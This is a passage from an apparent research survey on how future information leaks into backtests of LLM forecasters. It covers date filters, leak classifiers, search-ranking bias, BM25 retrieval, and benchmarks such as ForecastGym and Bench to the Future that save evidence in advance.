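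Four models answered 300 multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions without search, with date-filtered search, and with the same search plus the strict filter. Both search conditions used the same saved results, so changes in the live web can't have caused the differences between them. Scores run from 0 to 100, and random guessing scores about 34.

| Model | No search | Date filter and strict filter | Date filter only | Results the strict filter kept |
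|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45.5 | 56.1 | 72.5 | 42.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.5 | 58.1 | 73.2 | 40.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42.2 | 60.8 | 73.4 | 40.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 58.9 | 72.0 | 42.6% |

Adding the strict filter lowered scores by about 13 to 16 points. This comparison is better than one with the unrestricted web because many real backtests rely on a date filter alone. As *OracleProto* acknowledges, the drop does not measure leakage alone, because the filter also removes legitimate schedules and predictions.

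Screening can remove much of the evidence a forecaster would use. One question, with a forecast date of 15 April 2026, asked which book series would be nominated for a Hugo Award, a prize for science fiction and fantasy. In one run, the forecaster's four searches returned five results each, but it received only four of the 20 after screening. It named one of the four correct series. A forecaster with more evidence might have named more, but we can't tell from this test.

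The audit of the filter's output, which found the 137 leaks in 10,000 results, is stronger than the validation of either of the other two because people checked its classifications. They found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 unflagged results, which is consistent with a leak rate of up to about 0.3% among all unflagged results, or about 30 more cases. The true rate is therefore probably between 1.4% and 1.7%, provided the checkers could recognise leaks.

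This rate is the share of the remaining results that leak, not the share of leaks that the filter misses. If the filter keeps 42% of all results and 1.37% of those leak, the missed leaks make up about 0.6% of the original results. That is less than 2% of all leaks if a third of the original results leaked, but nearly 6% if only a tenth did. Two filters with the same residual rate can therefore differ greatly in quality.

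A forecaster gets at most 20 results per question, of which about 42% are retained, so it reads around eight. If leaks occur independently, its chance of seeing at least one is about 10%.

### Combining several layers

Murphy uses four defences, each aimed at a different route by which later information can reach the forecaster:

| Layer | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Date filter | Limits search results to earlier dates | Revised pages with old dates |
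| Leak classifier | A language model checks the search results | Later facts that it does not recognise |
| Date limits on data tools | Cut series off at the forecast date | Later revisions to earlier figures |
| Blocked addresses | Keep the forecaster away from sites that settle questions | The same answer on another site |

A second model flagged later information in 1.5% of the remaining search results. This is close to *OracleProto*'s rate, but the two audits used different models and instructions, so the similar rates don't show that the two systems are equally safe.

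Combining several checks works best when they fail on different pages. A check that misses 10% of leaks and another that misses 20% will together miss 2% if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if the second misses everything the first does. Two language models reading the same text are likely to share some mistakes, whereas blocking a site's address works regardless of what the page contains.

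A layer also protects only the tools it applies to. In the published outline of Murphy's system, the leak classifier checks web searches but not pages that the forecaster opens by URL. One example question was whether WorldAtlas.com, a geography website, would display the name "Gulf of America" before 1 July 2025. In one run, the forecaster opened a page on WorldAtlas.com, the site that would settle the question.

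That visit did not necessarily help the forecaster. The answer was "no", but its probability of "yes" rose from 5% to 65% at that step, after it read about the government's order to rename the gulf and a change on Google Maps. Also, if a website adopts a new name after the deadline, a forecaster that opens the current page might wrongly conclude that the change came in time. Later information can therefore make a score worse as well as better.

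### What deletion does to the evidence

Paleka and colleagues argue that a backtest can be too easy even if the screen finds every leak, because deleting a revised page does not restore its earlier text. If that text pointed to the wrong answer, a forecaster at the time had to cope with misleading evidence that is missing from the backtest.

The railway example from the section on archives shows how this can happen on a larger scale. Suppose that on 10 March ten web pages discuss when the new line will open. Six say May and four say the autumn. A forecaster that goes by the share of pages gives a 60% chance that the line will open by 30 June. The line is then delayed until the autumn. Editors update the six pages that said May, but leave the other four alone because they are still right.

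A reviewer with no access to the question or the answer now withholds the six updated pages because they all contain later information. The forecaster sees the other four, which all give autumn as the date. It gives a probability of 5% and scores 0.0025, whereas it would have scored 0.36 with the original pages. The scores differ even though no later information reached the forecaster and the reviewer made no mistake.

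This weakens Wang and colleagues' claim that screening by time alone, as their design does, can't tilt the evidence towards or away from the outcome. The reviewer doesn't know the outcome, but editors do, and they decide which pages to change. In this example the bias makes the forecaster look better than it is, whereas the answer-aware filter in the critics' example made it look worse.

Deleting pages can also make a question harder. If a newspaper adds the result to an article that had predicted it correctly, the reviewer withholds a good prediction. Nobody has measured whether deletion more often makes questions easier or harder. Pages that events have proved wrong seem more likely to be revised and therefore deleted, which would make backtests too easy on balance, but sites also update many pages routinely, regardless of what they said before.

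When FABench combines the archive with the web, it avoids part of the problem by replacing each page a search finds with the archived copy, if one exists. The Wikipedia revisions serve the same purpose. Deletion then affects only pages that the archive lacks.

Researchers could estimate the size of the bias using withheld pages that another archive saved shortly before the forecast date. The forecaster would answer the same questions twice, first without these pages and then with their old text. A worse score in the second run would mean that withholding the pages had made the test too easy.

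## Finding the right old pages, and saving them in advance

A researcher who recovers every page exactly as it read on the forecast date still has to decide which pages the forecaster sees. A search on that date would have returned perhaps ten results out of millions. If the researcher uses a search engine today to pick the ten, the selection can reflect what has happened since.

The notation from the first section can express this if the search also gets a date. Let $S_s(Q, W)$ be the results that a search engine, as it works at time $s$, returns for the queries $Q$ from the pages $W$. A researcher who restores all the old texts and searches them today gets

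$$S_T(Q, W_t),$$

but a forecaster on the forecast date would have read

$$S_t(Q, W_t).$$

Every page in $S_T(Q, W_t)$ was public at $t$, so the evidence meets the condition $E_t \subseteq W_t$, but the selection of pages can still provide clues about the outcome.

### Ranking with later knowledge

Paleka and colleagues credit the writer Gwern Branwen with the hypothesis that a date-limited search ranks an article higher if it became important after the cutoff. Google ranks results from 2022 with its current software, which may use links that other sites added later and word associations that its models learned from later text. Articles that proved right may have gained links and readers, and those that proved wrong may have fallen in the rankings or dropped out of the index.

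Suppose that in March, 100 articles discuss whether one company will take over another, and 20 of them consider it likely. A search in March returns ten articles, two of which consider it likely. A forecaster that uses this share as its probability answers 20%. The takeover happens in June. By the time of the backtest, the articles that considered it likely have attracted links, and the same search now returns six of them among its ten results. The forecaster answers 60%, and its squared error falls from 0.64 to 0.16. No page has changed, and a reviewer checking the ten articles for later information would find none.

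The effect is probably lopsided. If the takeover never happens, few people go back and link to the articles that expected nothing, so the ranking stays about the same and the forecaster still answers 20%, with an error of 0.04. If one in five such takeovers goes ahead, the expected score is

$$0.2 \times 0.64 + 0.8 \times 0.04 = 0.16$$

with the March ranking, but 0.064 with today's.

A search engine may also stop listing old pages. *Multiple Presents* (2009), an early study of this, describes how search engines tend to make websites appear more recent as they update their indexes, and may erase older records of the same pages. This can make date filters look worse over time. If an engine lists 90 genuine articles from some period and 10 misdated ones, a tenth of the results are wrong. If it later drops 60 of the genuine articles, the share of wrong results rises to a quarter.

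### The "jan 6" and "wuhan" searches

Paleka and colleagues looked for signs of later knowledge in search results. They searched for "jan 6", limiting results to before 2020. The first result had a wrong date and contained later information. The second was an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College, the body that formally elects the US president. They argue that this article ranked so high only because of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A search for "wuhan", limited to before December 2018, prominently returned pages on the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous during the COVID-19 pandemic.

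The misdated page is proof of a leak. The other results only suggest one, and Paleka and colleagues call such cases a strong hypothesis. Congress also counted the electoral votes on 6 January in 2017, so an article on the Electoral College could have matched the query before 2021. The institute in Wuhan existed in 2018 and would have appeared somewhere in the results of a search for the city. To show that later events raised these pages in the rankings, one would need the results that the same queries returned at the time.

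*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes Prophet Arena, a live benchmark that adds 20 events a day and gives every model the same collected evidence about each. In a later audit, the Prophet Arena team checked time-limited searches against results it had captured in advance. According to Tao and colleagues, the team acknowledges that search ranking leaks later knowledge and that its method of detecting leaks is fallible. The files it released omit the text of the pages, so other researchers can't use them to replay the forecasts exactly.

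A researcher with both the saved text and the original order of the results could measure how ranking alone affects scores. The forecaster would answer each question twice, reading the same number of saved pages each time. The pages would be selected by the original ranking in one run and by today's ranking in the other, so any consistent difference in the Brier score would come from the choice of pages.

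### Choosing archived pages by hand

A researcher can introduce the same bias without a search engine. Most requests to a web archive start from a page's address, which the researcher must already know. *Full-Text and URL Search Over Web Archives* (2021) reports that the Internet Archive, with more than 400 billion saved pages, offered a text search of only a few million documents. The Portuguese Web Archive let users search by words within a range of dates. Without such a tool, researchers tend to find addresses through today's search engines or links in later articles, both of which favour pages that later events made important.

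For example, suppose a bank fails in May, and newspapers praise an analyst who warned about it on her blog in February. A researcher building a backtest for March remembers the blog and fetches the February copy. The copy is authentic, but in March a forecaster would have had to pick this blog out of thousands, most of which contained no warning.

Old Wikipedia revisions have the same weakness. Suppose the question is who will next lead a party. The researcher collects the articles on five politicians whom newspapers named at the time, then adds the eventual winner, whom nobody had mentioned. All six texts are from the right date, but including an obscure member of parliament among the favourites strongly hints that she won. A forecaster that divided its probability equally would give her about 17%, although hardly anyone at the time would have given her even 1%. The researcher can avoid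 this by selecting articles with a rule that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as including every member of the party who sat in parliament on the forecast date.

### Ranking from earlier text alone

If a large collection of dated pages is available, a researcher can replace the search engine with a program that uses only the text of those pages. A common choice is BM25, a formula that scores each document by the words it shares with the query:

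$$\sum_{w \in Q} \text{idf}(w)\,\frac{f(w,d)\,(k+1)}{f(w,d) + k\left(1 - b + b\,|d|/\bar{\ell}\right)}.$$

Here $f(w,d)$ is the number of times the word $w$ appears in document $d$, $|d|$ is the document's length, and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average document length. The factor $\text{idf}(w)$ is larger for words that few documents contain. The constants $k$ and $b$ limit how much a document gains from repeating a word or from being long.

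If the researcher computes the averages and word counts from pages saved by the forecast date, the BM25 formula doesn't depend on later events. So for the query "jan 6", a concert listing could score as high as an article about Congress. But BM25 can't correct a biased collection. If someone added the analyst's blog to the collection because the bank failed, BM25 will still find it. FABench's news archive avoids that problem because Common Crawl collected it without regard to the questions.

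The program also has to remove later pages before it ranks the rest. If it first took the ten best matches from the whole collection and then deleted those from after the forecast date, later coverage of a war that did break out might fill nine of the ten places. A list with only one result would itself suggest that something happened. *FORECAST-DOJO* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by filtering its 18.8 million news articles by date before ranking.

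BM25 misses pages that use different words from the query, so a search for "rate hike" will not match an article in which the central bank "raises borrowing costs". Paleka and colleagues warn that simple word-matching may find much worse evidence, and suggest older embedding models as another option. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Ye and colleagues use an embedding model from 2025 and test forecasters on events from March to June 2026, so the model can't have learned which articles those events would make important.

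Ye and colleagues date articles less safely than they rank them. They use each article's publication or modification metadata, with the crawl time only as a fallback, so an article edited before the crawl can carry a date earlier than the edit. Although they screen events for content that reveals the outcome, using the crawl time for every article would be safer. Some articles would then reach the forecaster a few days late.

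*FutureSim* (2026), a benchmark that replays the news day by day, also relies on a fixed collection, because its developers found faults in the date filters of outside search services. The collection starts with about 7.12 million articles, and the benchmark adds 244,000 over 88 simulated days.

### Bench to the Future

General news crawls contain few company pages, filings or tables. For *Bench to the Future*, Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025) instead gathered pages for each question when they created that question. FutureSearch, the company behind the benchmark, describes the method in its post *Backtesting with LLMs*. Research agents collect everything they can find on the subject, typically 10,000 to 20,000 web addresses. Most are news stories, but some are datasets, government filings and analysts' reports. FutureSearch stores the text, and forecasters later search it with a tool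 called RetroSearch, without access to the internet.

A second edition, BTF-2, followed in 2026. It has 1,417 questions, which FutureSearch asked in October 2025 and resolved that December (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*). Each question comes with at least about 6,000 stored pages, and the average is about 10,100. Liptay and colleagues count 299 questions in the first edition.

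With so many pages, the benchmark can test how well an agent searches. One question was whether Brazil's Chamber of Deputies would pass a bill on recycling and reuse by the end of 2025. In one run, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 made 17 searches, mostly on the bill's number and progress, and answered 30%. It never searched for COP30, the UN climate summit that Brazil was about to host, although pages about it were available. In another run, a broader query found the summit, and the agent answered 35%. The chamber passed the bill 12 days before the summit opened.

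The order of the results matters a great deal because an agent typically reads only 5 to 20 of the 10,100 pages in full. According to Tao and colleagues, Bench to the Future uses live Google search to rank its stored pages, so the forecaster gets $S_T(Q, W_t)$, old text ranked by a newer search engine. BTF-2 uses the same RetroSearch system, so it probably has the same weakness. FutureSearch itself lists the choice of results as one reason a date-limited Google search leaks.

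A comparison in BTF-2 offers some indirect evidence on how much this matters. Liptay and colleagues had four models forecast after searching the stored pages themselves, and again from summaries that an earlier project had prepared from the live web. The table gives their Brier scores:

| Model | Own search of stored pages | Prepared summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
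| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 (on 1,300 questions) | 0.163 |

Searching the stored pages helped Claude considerably and GPT-5.4 a little, but the other two models did slightly worse. If the ranking strongly favoured pages that later proved important, searching should have helped all four. This counts against a very large effect from the ranking but can't exclude a moderate one, since the summaries may have been better than what the models weaker at searching could find.

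A different objection, from Chai and colleagues, is that stored collections no longer resemble the live web on which people use these agents. But Wildman and colleagues found that forecasts from stored pages were comparable to live forecasts on open questions, and Bosse (2025) found much the same for 89 general research tasks. Similar scores don't prove that the evidence was equivalent, because missing pages would make forecasts worse, a ranking informed by later knowledge would make them better, and the two effects could cancel out.

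### Saving the search results as well

ForecastGym removes the ranking problem by recording $S_t(Q, W_t)$ directly. Tao and colleagues, whose repeated searches showed how badly date filters leak, began their first collection on 14 September 2026 and ran it for two weeks. They chose 150 questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, excluding any with a market price below 10% or above 90%.

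The collection works as follows:

1. Every two days, a language model writes up to four queries for each question. They cover the source that will settle it, the latest news, how often similar events occur, and reasons why the likely outcome might not happen.
2. A program sends these queries to Exa, Parallel, Serper and Tavily.
3. If a service's results leave a gap, the model writes up to two more queries for that service.
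4. The program stores each result with its query, its source and the time of retrieval.
5. Collection ends before the event starts. If a collection comes too late, the researchers mark it as missed and don't reconstruct it.

The result was 614 evidence states, each containing what the services returned for one question at one time. Together they hold about 131,000 search results.

The results changed quickly. At a question's second collection, 71% of the addresses were new, and at every later collection more than 40% were. A question accumulated 374 different addresses on average over its lifetime, compared with 133 at a single collection, so one snapshot would contain only about a third of the total.

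These figures overstate how fast new information appeared, because the language model wrote new queries each time and a service can return an old page for the first time. A single snapshot is also enough if the forecast date is the day of the snapshot. Researchers need more than one to test forecasts at several dates or to study how a forecaster revises its forecast. One ForecastGym question was whether a new release would have a Metascore, an average of critics' ratings, above 90. Scores above that threshold appeared the day after the release, and the models' forecasts rose sharply at the next collection. A forecaster with only an earlier snapshot could not have used those scores to revise its forecast.

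The four services also found very different pages, with four in five addresses coming from only one of them. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.212 with Parallel's results and 0.255 with Serper's, a larger difference than Tao and colleagues found between models. The pages a forecaster would have found on a given day therefore depend on the search service, so a backtest has to specify which service it is meant to reproduce.

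### The costs of saving in advance

Researchers who save pages for particular questions have to choose the questions before they know which ones will matter. If a crisis begins that none of the questions cover, they have no saved pages about it. The available questions may also cover few subjects. Of the 6,754 candidate questions that Tao and colleagues screened, more than nine in ten were about sports, and only 279 were suitable.

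Choosing questions early also has an advantage, because questions written afterwards often reflect hindsight. Paleka and colleagues cite a benchmark that generates questions from news reports. One of its questions, which nobody would have thought to ask in October 2024, is whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November.

A later agent can't run new web searches on ForecastGym's questions, so it reads the results of the queries written in September, even if it would have written better ones. This is a serious limitation, because missing facts seem to account for many poor forecasts. Tao and colleagues had a language model examine 111 states in which forecasts were much worse than the market price. It attributed nearly three times as much of the shortfall to public information the forecasters had not received as to information they had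 misread. Usually another search service had returned the missing fact, or no query had looked for it.

An agent can still search within the saved results. In one test, Gemini wrote up to three queries, and BM25 picked the matching pages from everything collected so far. Gemini's Brier score was 0.249, worse than the 0.227 it got when it read the whole collection. This fits the warning that simple word-matching can miss useful evidence, but the difference may be due to chance, and the test doesn't compare BM25 with a modern search engine on the same pages.

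Bench to the Future allows new queries, but only among the pages its agents gathered. As Wang and colleagues point out, a forecaster can't reach any other page, however relevant. On 89 of 200 difficult BTF-2 questions, none of Claude Opus 4.6's eight forecasts was on the right side of 50%. Liptay and colleagues can't tell whether the stored pages lacked the crucial fact, the question was too hard, or the outcome was a genuine surprise.

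Saved questions also become less useful as new models learn the outcomes in training. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data extends to January 2026, appeared to use knowledge from after October 2025 in its BTF-2 forecasts. Tao and colleagues therefore rank a model only on questions collected after its release. Every new model then needs a new collection, and the old ones are useful mainly for testing existing models with different prompts, search services and ways of keeping notes. The rule may be stricter than necessary. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came out after ForecastGym's questions had settled, but it showed no sign of knowing the answers. When given no evidence, it scored 0.266, worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

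Collecting new evidence can be cheap. Search fees for ForecastGym's two weeks came to about $130. Running agents on a large benchmark costs more. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) puts one pass through BTF-3, the third edition, at about $2,000 with a frontier model and more than $6,000 with the newest models at their highest effort. That edition had 1,907 questions, and FutureSearch (2026) later listed 2,386.

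FutureSearch crawled BTF-3's pages before each question resolved, but not necessarily before the forecast date, so its tools also apply a cutoff date to each question. That cutoff is safe if it is applied to crawl times, but not if it is applied to publication dates.
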